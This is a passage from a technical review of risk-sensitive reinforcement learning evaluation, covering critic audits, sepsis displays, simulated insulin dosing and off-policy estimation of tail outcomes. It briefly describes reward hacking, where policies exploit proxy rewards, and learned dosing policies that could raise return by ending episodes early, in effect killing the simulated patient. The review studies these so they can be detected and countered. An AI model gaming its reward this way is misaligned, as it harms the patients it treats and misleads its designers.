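IQN's predicted CVaR helped in Breakout (79% against 42%) but hurt in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no rule for deciding in advance when to trust the advice. The samples are small, and situations from the same training run are not independent, so the reported p-value of 0.045 overstates the evidence that QR-DQN's advice in Seaquest is worse than a coin flip.

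The results for the mean are also poor. The audit found no confirmed trade-offs, so the safer action probably also had the higher true mean in most of these situations. If so, QR-DQN predicted the wrong order for the two actions' means in more than half of the Breakout cases. Part of what looks like a failure to predict risk may therefore be a general failure to predict returns.

### How far the audit's result goes

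The audit is a single-author preprint about small video games, and its main result, 40 to 95%, applies only to the largest claims. Ranking by predicted gap selects the situations where the critic's errors are largest. The test also cannot refute small claims, because a claim is refuted only if it exceeds the upper end of the measured range. Prasad says this partly explains why refutations drop further down the ranking.

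Some of his stronger conclusions depend on there being real trade-offs to detect. He reports correlations of −0.11 to 0.08 between predicted and real gaps and concludes that the critics have no usable information about risk. But if the real gap is close to zero almost everywhere, its measured values differ mainly through sampling noise, which even a good critic could not predict. The same problem affects a comparison in which he shuffled QR-DQN's claims among situations. The audit refuted 81% of the shuffled top claims and 79% of the originals, but a false claim stays false when moved to another situation without a trade-off. He also found that the best recalibration shrank the top claims to 12–22% of their size, roughly as it should where there is little real risk to report.

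The audit shows that these critics often predict trade-offs that do not exist. It provides less evidence about how well they would rank real ones. They ranked real trade-offs almost perfectly in the corridor, but there the policy observed the size of each gamble and the result was immediate. A dose of insulin that causes low blood sugar three hours later is a harder case, because the critic has to pass the risk back through 36 of its own predictions. Prasad acknowledges that he has no known answers for faint risks of this kind.

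Better training does not seem to solve the problem. In Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of QR-DQN's top claims after 500,000 training steps and 83% after three million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Training for CVaR at α = 0.25 left the refutation rate between 88 and 98%. Averaging five critics helped somewhat, reducing the rate from 95 to 57% in Asterix and producing eight confirmed trade-offs in Breakout, but the rate in Seaquest barely changed. The false claims also differed from run to run. When one critic predicted a large trade-off, the others trained on the same game typically predicted less than 4% of it.

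Prasad suspects that one cause is that each critic learned from its own predictions while the policy it described kept changing. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes that cause by training critics on a fixed policy. It compared their predictions with real returns for 1,578 pairs of situation and action and found C51 the most accurate. But in an earlier comparison by Dong and colleagues, C51's predictions were noisy, and the Wasserstein distance between the predictions of the group's own method and the real returns was a third of the best competitor's. The 2026 paper attributes such differences to comparing critics trained under different policies with returns from yet another policy.

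To use a critic, an evaluator should first freeze the policy and then train a new critic on it. Even then, a small average distance between the predicted and real distributions can hide errors in the tail, and a correct mean doesn't guarantee that the predicted distribution is correct. In an experiment in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), one training method could collapse the predicted distribution while keeping its mean close to the means from methods that fitted the distribution well.

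### Predicted distributions as clinical displays

Before these audits, two groups had proposed showing predicted distributions to doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained a categorical critic to compare nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was mainly +15 for survival and −15 for death. For each treatment, the doctor would see the predicted distribution, the disagreement among 25 critics trained on different samples of the records, and how likely clinicians were to choose that treatment. A score combines the predicted mean with this likelihood and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, using weights the doctor can set. The score does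 not use the shape of the distribution.

In patients held out from training, the average predicted distributions for those who later died had two peaks as early as 48 hours before death, and the peak for death grew as death approached. For survivors, most of the probability lay near the upper end. This shows that the critic can tell sicker patients from healthier ones, but not that 30% of patients die when it predicts a 30% chance of death. Its probabilities may not match real death rates because Nanayakkara and colleagues deliberately showed it deaths and near-death situations more often than they occur in the records, which they acknowledge introduces bias. The critic also assumes that its own policy will make every later decision, so its predicted distribution doesn't apply if a doctor accepts one recommendation and then returns to usual care.

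In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) applied Clements and colleagues' method to 752 patient states and 25 dose combinations. They first tested its estimates of ignorance and chance on two grids. The ignorance estimate for a square rose when they hid 99% of the data about it, and the chance estimate rose when there was wind near a cliff. In the hospital data, states that the policy rarely visited tended to have higher ignorance estimates. They also sketched a display that turns the ignorance estimate into a confidence score for each recommendation and the chance estimate into a forecast of how much the patient's outcome might vary.

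That is a sensible check on the confidence score, but it does not compare the predicted variation with what happened to patients. Festor and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the most uncertain cases and leave high-confidence cases to the program. A shared error would do the most damage in those high-confidence cases, because it produces high confidence and a wrong forecast together. Neither paper claims to show better patient outcomes. Nanayakkara and colleagues call for clinical verification, and Festor and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept.

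Prasad's audit cannot be repeated in a hospital because doctors cannot return a patient to the same starting state. They can compare the critic's predictions with outcomes across many patients, but only if those patients received the treatment the predictions were for. An evaluator using existing records first has to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. *Fitted Q-evaluation* does this by training another critic, which also needs to be checked.

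### What a critic's output can be used for

A critic's mistakes matter less when real outcomes can correct them. In simulation, an evaluator can use the critic's predictions to choose where to test, much as Uesato and colleagues used predicted falls to find failures. If the critic is wrong, the evaluator wastes some episodes, but importance weights still correct for the uneven sampling. A predicted CVaR in a table of results has no such correction, so the CVaR, failure rates and policy comparisons in a safety report should come from complete episodes, with the critic's figure beside them, labelled as a prediction.

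If a device will show predictions to patients or doctors, evaluators should also test those predictions. Suppose a critic predicts the 10% quantile of the return at the start of each of 1,000 new simulated episodes. If returns vary continuously and the predictions are right, about 100 returns should fall below their predicted quantiles, and sampling error would usually keep the count between 81 and 119. A count of 300 would mean that these bad outcomes are three times as common as predicted. The evaluator has to discount returns the same way the critic does, or they can't be compared with the predictions.

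A critic could pass this test by predicting the same distribution for every patient, which wouldn't help anyone choose a dose. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test separately for patients the critic rates as high risk and low risk. The evaluator should also restart the simulator from points where the critic rates one dose as safer than another, and try both doses. A *conformal* method, such as the one in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), uses separate calibration data to build intervals that should contain a stated share of returns, for example 90%. This can correct a displayed range that is too narrow on average, but it doesn't show how bad the other 10% of returns are.

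## Insulin dosing in simulated patients

Researchers test learned insulin policies almost entirely in simulation, because a bad policy could kill a real patient. Most use the UVA/Padova simulator, whose equations describe how glucose enters the blood from the liver and gut and how injected insulin lowers it. In the version Fox and colleagues used, 13 numbers describe a virtual patient's state, but the policy receives only the sensor readings and past doses.

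### What the simulator covers

Fox and colleagues say that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the simulator as a substitute for animal trials. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, say more narrowly that it can replace certain preclinical trials. A good result in the simulator can therefore replace some animal experiments, but not a trial in people. Both groups used an open-source version of the simulator and added their own meals or disturbances, so the approval does not cover everything in their tests.

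The open-source version simulates ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. It does not distinguish patients by sex or ethnicity, and Fox and colleagues warn that it may not capture how a person's glucose regulation changes over time. Meals and insulin are the only inputs in their tests, so the virtual patients never exercise or fall ill. With 30 patients, the worst-off tenth is only three patients, and a physiology that occurs in one person in a hundred may be missing.

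The simulated meals also limit which failures the test can reveal. In Fox and colleagues' schedule, each main meal occurs on 95% of days and each of three snacks on 30%. Portion sizes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean. A dinner twice the usual size is almost seven standard deviations above the mean. Such dinners practically never occur, even in 90,000 simulated days, so a policy that fails only after them would pass the test.

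### Measures of dangerous glucose

Time below 70 mg/dL and time below 54 mg/dL measure how long glucose stays low, but not how far it drops past the threshold. A reading of 69 and a reading of 40 add the same amount to time below 70. Risk scores instead give each reading $b$ a penalty that grows with its distance from a safe level. The *low blood glucose index* (LBGI) averages such penalties over $n$ readings and ignores high glucose:

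$$\text{LBGI}=\frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{f(b_i),0\}^2, \qquad f(b)=1.509\,\big[(\ln b)^{1.084}-5.381\big].$$

The function $f$ is zero at about 112 mg/dL and negative below that. The *Magni risk*, which Fox and colleagues used as their reward with the sign reversed, penalises high readings too:

$$\text{risk}(b)=10\,\big\{3.35506\,\big[(\ln b)^{0.8353}-3.7932\big]\big\}^2 .$$

Their paper omits the inner brackets, and without them the risk at 70 mg/dL no longer equals the risk at 280 mg/dL. With the brackets, the risk is about 22 at both levels, slightly less than the 25 that the paper gives.

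| Glucose (mg/dL) | Contribution to LBGI | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 75 |
| 54 | 18 | 43 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 110 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 180 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 280 | 0 | 22 |

On the Magni scale, an hour at 40 mg/dL adds as much risk as a day at 180. Both scores therefore respond to deep lows far more than mean glucose does. But each is an average over readings, so, like time below range, it doesn't show how the lows were distributed. An evaluator has to calculate the score separately for each day, episode or patient to see that.

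The *control-variability grid* shows that distribution across patients. Each patient is one point, plotted by their lowest and highest glucose during the test. Lines at 70 and 90 mg/dL for the minimum, and at 180 and 300 for the maximum, divide the plot into nine zones. A patient in the best zone stayed between 90 and 180 throughout, while one in the worst zone went both below 70 and above 300. Because minima and maxima get more extreme as a test gets longer, evaluators often drop the lowest and highest 2.5% of readings before plotting. In a ten-day run, 2.5% is six hours of readings, so this can remove an entire severe low from the plot.

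The *catastrophic-failure rate*, which Fox and colleagues define as the share of episodes with glucose below 5 mg/dL, also depends on the length of the test. For their policies adapted from other patients, the rate was 0.22% in ten-day episodes and 0.05% in three-day episodes. They conclude correctly that a longer episode is more likely to fail, but both rates come to roughly 0.02% per simulated day. Failure rates from two papers therefore need to be converted to the same length of time before they are compared.

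### Learning to avoid bad episodes

Keramati and colleagues studied how quickly a program could learn a policy that maximises the CVaR of the return at α = 0.25. For actions the program has rarely tried, their method moves some probability from the worst predicted returns to the best possible return. This optimistic estimate makes the program more likely to try those actions. The comparison program had the same CVaR target but explored by sometimes picking random actions.

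The policy chose one of six insulin doses after each of five meals. Keramati and colleagues added random errors to the doses and delayed some injections so that outcomes would vary. They tuned both programs on one virtual adult and tested them on three others. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of episodes with severely high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for one adult, 2.3% to 1.4% for another and 3.3% to 1.7% for the third.

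These figures count episodes during learning, including those before the program had learned much, so they are not failure rates of finished policies. They also don't show that optimising CVaR prevents severe episodes, because both programs did so. Keramati and colleagues left out a program that maximises the mean because it has a different objective, but comparing against one would have been more useful to a patient.

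Fox and colleagues tested their policies on all 30 virtual patients and compared them with ordinary controllers. One was a *PID controller*, which sets the dose from how far glucose is above a target, how far it has been off target in total, and how fast it is changing. Another gave insulin at a fixed background rate with extra for each meal, much as a person with diabetes would. The table shows medians over ten-day episodes, with the range of the middle half of episodes in brackets.

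| Method | Meals announced | Magni risk | Time below 70 mg/dL | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 1.98% (0.3–5.5) | 0.12% |
| Learned from scratch | No | 6.50 | 0.73% (0–1.8) | 0.07% |
| Learned, adapted from another patient | No | 6.83 | 1.04% (0–2.5) | 0.22% |
| Manual dosing rule | Yes | 8.34 | 2.60% (0–7.2) | 0.26% |
| PID plus meal doses | Yes | 8.31 | 3.23% (0–8.8) | 0.00% |
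| Learned plus meal doses | Yes | 4.24 | 0.00% (0–0.9) | 0.00% |

Which methods look safest depends on the measure. PID with meal doses had the highest median time below 70 mg/dL but no catastrophic failures. Patients on the adapted policies spent about half as long below 70 mg/dL as those on plain PID, but the adapted policies failed more often. The order of the three methods with failure rates of 0.07%, 0.12% and 0.22% is uncertain, because those rates correspond to only about 6, 11 and 20 failures in 9,000 episodes, and episodes of the same patient are not independent.

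According to the paper's summary, total time below 70 mg/dL fell from 4,610 days to 6, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Even with the best method, a quarter of episodes had glucose below 70 for at least 0.9% of the time. Across the 90,000 simulated days, those episodes alone would account for about 200 days below 70.

The adapted policies are the clearest example of the typical result improving while catastrophic failures became more common. Each policy was first trained on another patient in the same age group. Before any training on the new patient, the median risk was 10.31 and there were no catastrophic failures. The failure rate rose to 0.5% early in training and was 0.22% by the end, when the median risk had dropped to 6.83. Fox and colleagues suggest that the policies may have learned to dose too aggressively.

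Some of the most effective safety measures were simple. Every reward was negative, so a policy could raise its return by ending the episode early. An episode ended early only when glucose reached an extreme level, which in effect meant killing the patient. A penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode this way cut the failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2% on six patients. On seven difficult patients, training with new meals and sensor errors each time, rather than repeating the same ones, cut the rate from 2.05% to 0.15%.

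Fox and colleagues also tried keeping only the best of three training runs for each patient, judged on validation data. The policies trained from scratch then had no catastrophic failures, compared with 0.07% before. But this test had only 3,000 episodes, so by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

### A healthy average with five hours of lows a day

In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) tested a policy that checks each dose against a learned model's forecast of glucose over the next 30 minutes. If the forecast glucose, with a margin for error, is too low or drops too fast, the program searches for the largest dose that passes the check. The table gives averages over virtual adults and 14 simulated days.

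| Controller | Mean glucose (mg/dL) | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meal doses | 211.7 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| PID | 98.5 | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Learned, with a conventional prediction model | 100.5 | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| Learned, with the new forecast check | 123.8 | 83.8% | 8.8% |

Patients on the PID controller spent more than five hours a day below 70 mg/dL, even though their mean glucose of 98.5 mg/dL would give an excellent A1C result and their time in range was above the clinical goal of 70%. Fixed meal doses avoided lows completely, but only by leaving glucose too high most of the time. The new method improved on PID by both measures, but its patients still spent 8.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, which is more than two hours a day and over twice the usual clinical limit of 4%.

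The PID result is weak evidence about PID controllers in general. Fox and colleagues tuned their PID controller separately for each patient to minimise risk, and its median time below 70 was 2%. The patients and meals differed, but a gap this large suggests that the 2025 study's PID controller was poorly tuned. The size of the new method's 60% reduction in lows depends on how bad that baseline was.

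The meal schedule may also have favored the learned policies, because every patient ate the same four meals at the same times each day. When Fox and colleagues made meal times more regular for one virtual adult, the median risk dropped by 24% for their learned policy and by 12% for PID. The forecast covers only 30 minutes, but rapid-acting insulin takes one to two hours to peak, so a dose can pass the check and still cause low blood sugar later.

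Liu and colleagues report their main average time in range as 87.9% in the summary but 83.75% in the results, and they describe it as covering six adults in one place and ten in another. They also tested a policy on an adult it had not trained on, where it achieved 88.9% time in range with 3.8% below 70. They compare this with PID figures of 75.1% and 24.8%, but those match a different adult in their results table. For the correct adult, PID had 89.3% in range and 10.0% below 70, so the learned policy reduced lows but did not increase time in range.

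### Large differences between patients

Averages over patients can also hide people for whom a policy works badly. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) trained policies that recommend once an hour whether to eat, inject insulin or do nothing. It simulated each of 25 real adults with a separate glucose predictor, trained on that person's sensor and pump records, instead of using the UVA/Padova simulator. Each test episode lasted one simulated day, and the simulated patients always followed the advice. The table compares the two best policies with a policy that chose actions at random and with the patients' own records. The ± values are standard deviations across patients.

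| Policy | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Variation in glucose relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL-BC | 85.5 ± 19.9% | 0.5 ± 1.3% | 15% |
| TD3-BC | 83.8 ± 21.9% | 0.5 ± 1.2% | 15% |
| Random actions | 61.8 ± 26.4% | 5.9 ± 11.7% | 21% |
| Patients' records | 77.4 ± 11.5% | 1.4 ± 1.6% | 29% |

CQL-BC's average time in range is eight points above the patients' own, but its results vary much more. Time in range cannot exceed 100%, so with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 20 points, some results must have been very poor. Khamesian and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 patients had more than 70% time in range. Even if those 21 were as spread out as possible, at least one of the other four must have been at about 52% or less. The paper's chart of each patient's time in range is more useful to a doctor than the standard deviation because it shows which patients do poorly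 under the policy.

The predictors probably also make severe outcomes look too rare. Simulated glucose varied less under random doses of insulin and food than in the patients' real lives. Part of the difference may come from comparing single simulated days with whole records. But a predictor trained to be accurate on average tends to smooth out sudden swings, and its errors can accumulate as the program feeds its predictions back into it. The 0.5% of time spent below 70 is therefore weak evidence about lows in real patients, even if they would eat and inject exactly as told, which is assumed in the simulation.

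### Patients outside the training group

Fox and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient, but this took 16.5 simulated years of data per person, and adapting an existing policy still took more than two. A practical system would have to work from early on for people it has never seen. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how well policies do this, using eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits across three age groups and three kinds of treatment (type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one). In their simulator, the policy recommends insulin and meals, and a model of patient behaviour determines whether the patient accepts each recommendation.

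Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients frequently broke them on new ones. This happened across all the age groups, diabetes types and algorithm families. A limit on expected cost during training applies only to the training patients. A limit on CVaR would not fix this, because it also doesn't cover kinds of patient missing from the training group.

Kwon and colleagues propose a *shield*, a separate program that checks the policy's recommendations while the policy is in use. A learned model uses recent data to estimate how the individual patient responds, then predicts glucose for the policy's most likely recommendations. The shield makes recommendations much less probable if the model predicts they will lead to high or low glucose. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates regardless of the prediction. Adding the shield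 increased time in range by 13 to 14% for two strong algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and reduced average risk.

The shield switches off its predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small prediction errors in that range led it to recommend carbohydrates repeatedly. The policy therefore operates without that check at some glucose levels that are already low. Even when the shield is active, it lowers the probability of a risky recommendation but cannot rule one out. A gain in average time in range could also come entirely from patients who were already doing fairly well. An evaluator needs results for each new patient with and without the shield to see whether it protects those most at risk.

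### Worst-case results when the reward is uncertain

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which comes from a different group than the forecasting study, addresses uncertainty about the reward itself, so its "worst" score describes neither a patient nor an episode. Designers often train a policy on a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and the policy may exploit the difference. In the glucose test, the proxy was the expected cost of treatment to the patient, while the true reward was based on Magni risk.

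The method starts from a reference policy, in this case one trained to imitate a PID controller. It then considers every reward function that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy encounters. For each candidate policy, a formula finds the reward function in this set under which the policy does worst. With rewards scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the policy's mean reward in that case is

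$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the policy's mean proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the situations it encounters and the doses it gives differ from those of the reference policy. At $r=0.9$, the true reward could be 0.9 times the proxy plus 0.44 times something unrelated to it. The formula assumes that the unrelated part is as unfavourable as possible. The closer the policy stays to the reference, the less this part can lower its true reward.

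The "Max-Min" policy maximises this worst score. Liu, Sun and Zheng compare it with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They also test a version of ORPO with a better-trained estimate of that departure.

| Method | True return (thousands) | Worst score, $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.0 | −27.54 |
| ORPO, better estimate | 6.3 | −8.79 |
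| Max-Min | 6.3 | −1.71 |

The last two methods tie on true return, but their worst scores are −8.79 and −1.71. Both scores are averages over simulated episodes, calculated with a hypothetical reward instead of the true one. In the terms of the earlier definition, they are worst-case bounds on a mean, taken over a set of reward functions. Two policies with the same worst score could therefore treat their worst-off patients very differently, and Max-Min's better score doesn't show that it protects its worst-off patients better.

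The choice of $r$ matters too. A correlation of 0.9 means the proxy is already a good guide, so the set contains only fairly mild alternatives. Liu and colleagues picked the value that gave the best worst-case score. For glucose, this was the highest value they tried, although nobody had established that treatment cost and health risk correlate that closely.

The reported numbers also cast doubt on the worst score. Max-Min's mean proxy reward is 102.66. If all the results share one scale, the formula implies that no reward in the set could give this policy a mean above about 187, yet its reported true return is 6,300. The results may use different scales. If they don't, either the estimate of $\chi^2$ is too low or the true reward lies outside the set, and in either case the worst score is not a reliable bound. Liu and colleagues say that the network used to estimate $\chi^2$ may miss rare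 situations in the glucose task.

### Three policies with the same mean

An invented example shows how to report results so that readers can tell which patients have bad outcomes and when. Ten virtual patients spend 100 simulated days under each of three policies, and the evaluator records the share of each day that glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

- Policy A gives every patient 2% every day, or about half an hour.
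- Policy B gives nine patients 0.5% every day, about seven minutes, and the tenth patient 15.5%, or 3.7 hours.
- Policy C gives every patient 15.5% on one day in ten and 0.5% on the other days.

A, B and C all have a mean of 2%, within the clinical goal of less than 4%. If the evaluator pools all 1,000 patient-days, B and C have identical distributions, with 100 days at 15.5% and 900 at 0.5%, so no measure calculated from the pooled days, including CVaR, can distinguish them. If the evaluator first averages each patient's days, C becomes identical to A, because every patient has a mean of 2%. The evaluator therefore needs both calculations to distinguish all three.

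The table below is a complete report. All values are shares of time below 70 mg/dL, except in the rows for sample size and share of patients. Brackets show 95% intervals, which the evaluator computes by resampling whole patients because the conclusion is meant to apply to new patients.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Patient-days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
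| Effective number of independent days | undefined | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Mean | 2.0% (2.0–2.0) | 2.0% (0.5–5.0) | 2.0% (2.0–2.0) |
| Median day | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 95th percentile of days | 2.0% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| CVaR by day, α = 0.1 | 2.0% (2.0–2.0) | 15.5% (0.5–15.5) | 15.5% (15.5–15.5) |
| Median patient | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| CVaR by patient, α = 0.1 | 2.0% (2.0–2.0) | 15.5% (0.5–15.5) | 2.0% (2.0–2.0) |
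| Worst patient | 2.0% | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Upper 95% limit on the share of patients who average 15% or more | 26% | 39% | 26% |

With ten patients and α = 0.1, CVaR by patient is the worst patient's result. Policy B has a high CVaR by patient, so the evaluator should find out what is different about the tenth patient. Policy C has a high CVaR by day but not by patient, so the evaluator should look at what happened on the bad days, such as a late dinner or a faulty sensor.

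The intervals for B are wide because they depend heavily on one patient, who is missing from 35% of the resamples. Running more days would not narrow them. The zero-width intervals for A and C understate the uncertainty, because they reflect only the ten patients in the test, who all had the same results. The last row shows that patients averaging 15% or more could still make up as much as 26% of the population under A or C, even though none of the ten did. For C, chance also affects how many bad days occur. If bad days are independent and the evaluator also resamples days within each patient, the interval for the mean becomes 1.7 to 2.3%.

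The results also depend on episode length. If C had exactly one bad day in each ten-day episode, every episode would have 2% of time below range, and the bad days would not show up in the results. If the bad days came at random, some episodes would contain two or three, and CVaR would be about 4.8%. The report should therefore state the episode length used for each result. It should also repeat the table for time below 54 mg/dL, because 3.7 hours at 68 mg/dL and 3.7 hours at 45 mg/dL produce the same entries in the current table.

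## Estimating tail outcomes from patient records

Virtual patients are only as realistic as the equations behind them. Hospital records describe real patients, but those patients received the doses their doctors chose, not the ones a new policy would have given. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate how the new policy would have performed. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained policies on healthcare data. Of these, 45 evaluated the policy only on past records, two used a simulator, and three included a trial in people.

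### What the records have to contain

The method depends on three assumptions, and violating any of them can add more error to an estimate of the tail than to an estimate of the mean.

*Overlap* means that doctors sometimes gave similar patients the doses that the new policy would give. Suppose the policy would give 10% of patients a dose that no doctor gave to anyone like them. The records still cover the other 90%, so they give a rough idea of the mean. But the uncovered 10% could make up the entire worst tenth, so CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as high as the largest possible loss.

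The records must also include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome, a condition called *no unmeasured confounding*. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, studied two anaesthetic drugs in burn patients aged 65 or over. In intensive care, 12.1% of patients who received only propofol died, compared with 6.9% of those who also received ketamine. However, the ketamine group had less inflammation at the start, and doctors may have preferred ketamine for patients who looked more stable. Yuan and colleagues adjusted for the recorded differences but acknowledge that they could not adjust for doctors' unrecorded impressions. If doctors did choose this way, any policy that gives more ketamine will look safer than it is.

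Hospital records rarely come from a device that chose each dose at random and logged the probabilities, which would keep confounding from being a problem. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how likely a doctor was to give each dose.

Finally, the data must show events in the order they happened. If a nurse sees a low glucose reading at 10:05 and cuts the insulin at 10:13, the reading must come first. Otherwise, a program may learn that cutting insulin causes low glucose.

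### Reweighting the outcomes

The weights work as they do in importance sampling, except that the doses now have the wrong probabilities instead of the test conditions. Take a single decision. A patient arrives in condition $x$, receives dose $a$ and has cost $C$. Doctors give the dose with probability $\beta(a\mid x)$ and the new policy would give it with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. The mix of patients and the effect of each dose are the same in both cases, so only the ratio of these probabilities matters:

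$$P_\pi(C\le t)=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w\,\mathbf{1}\{C\le t\}\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\beta(a\mid x)} .$$

With $n$ records, the evaluator estimates the outcome distribution by

$$\hat F(t)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{C_i\le t\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Dividing each record's weight by the sum of the weights gives probabilities that add up to 1. The *plug-in* estimate of CVaR is the CVaR of this weighted distribution. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the records from worst outcome to best, selects the worst ones until they account for a fraction α of the total weight, and takes the weighted average of their outcomes.

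Here are five records:

| Cost | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

The weighted mean is $0.2\times10+0.16\times20+0.04\times100=9.2$. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the last two records, so CVaR is

$$\frac{0.04\times100+0.16\times20}{0.2}=36 .$$

Without weights, the mean is 26 and the CVaR is 100. The new policy looks much safer than the doctors, mainly because it would choose the dose given to the patient with the worst outcome only a fifth as often as they did.

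That conclusion depends heavily on the weight of 0.2. That weight could come from a policy that gives such patients the dose 10% of the time when doctors gave it 50% of the time. If doctors actually gave it only 25% of the time, the correct weight is 0.4. After the evaluator rescales the shares to add up to 100%, the mean rises from 9.2 to 12.7 and CVaR rises from 36 to about 51. If the record were missing, CVaR would be 18, so this one patient largely determines the estimated tail.

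The usual check on the weights, the effective sample size, does not reveal this. It is 4.0 for all five records, which looks adequate, but only 1.5 for the two records in the tail. Evaluators should report both figures. Recalculating CVaR with different weights also helps show how much hidden confounding would change the conclusion. If each weight in the example could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, CVaR could be anywhere from 16 to 77.

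### Long treatments leave few usable records

When treatment involves many decisions, a patient record's weight is the product of the weights for each decision, as in long simulated episodes. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that most of these products shrink toward zero while a few become extremely large. For example, if a policy always gives the same dose in the same situation, a record gets a weight of zero if the doctor deviated from the policy even once.

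Suppose doctors agree with such a policy 90% of the time, independently at each decision. If they make a decision every four hours for two days, 28% of records match the policy throughout. If they make one every hour, only 0.6% do. That would leave about 64 out of 10,000 patients, and the worst tenth would be about six people.

A policy with some randomness avoids weights of exactly zero, but the weights still vary more with every decision. If the mean squared weight of each decision is 1.1, the mean squared weight of a record with 48 independent decisions is 97. Twenty thousand such records then contain about as much information as 206 records from patients who had followed the new policy. Evaluators can group decisions into longer intervals so that there are fewer of them, but this can damage the data in other ways.

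### Off-Policy Risk Assessment

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, developed a general method for single decisions. The program first estimates the whole outcome distribution under the new policy, then calculates the mean, variance, CVaR and other measures from it. An error bound for the distribution provides error bounds for all these measures at once. If the estimated distribution is nowhere more than ε from the true one, and costs lie between 0 and $D$, then

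$$|\text{error in the mean}|\le D\varepsilon,\qquad |\text{error in CVaR}_\alpha|\le \frac{D\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.1, the guarantee for CVaR is ten times looser than the one for the mean. VaR has no such guarantee, because a tiny change in the distribution can change VaR greatly.

The size of ε depends on the weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\frac{4\,w_{\max}\ln(4/\delta)}{n}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

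when the evaluator knows the doctors' probabilities and does not let the estimated distribution exceed 1. Suppose no weight is above 5 and the mean squared weight is 2, which would be a favourable case. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 9% of the range for the mean and 92% of the range for CVaR at α = 0.1. Reducing the latter to 10% takes about 720,000 patients. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these bounds, but the calculation shows how little a database of ordinary size can guarantee about the tail.

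A *doubly robust* estimator can reduce the error by adding a model. For each patient and dose, the model predicts the probability $m$ that the cost exceeds $t$. The records then correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat P_\pi(C>t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m(t;x_i,\pi)+w_i\big(\mathbf{1}\{C_i>t\}-m(t;x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $m(t;x_i,\pi)$ averages the predictions over the doses that the new policy might give. For the patient with a cost of 100 and a weight of 0.2, set $t$ to 25 and suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of exceeding 25 under the new policy and a 40% chance with the dose the patient received. The patient contributes $0.05+0.2\times(1-0.4)=0.17$ to the sum. If the weight doubles, the contribution rises by 0.12, compared with 0.20 for an estimate that uses the weights alone. The estimate depends less on the exact weight because the weight multiplies only the difference between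 the outcome and the model's prediction.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, its estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are correct. But both rely on the same recorded variables, so hidden confounding can make both wrong.

The correction can also produce impossible estimates, such as a negative probability, or a higher probability for a cost above 50 than for a cost above 25. Huang and colleagues fix this by adjusting the estimated cumulative distribution so that it never decreases and stays between 0 and 1.

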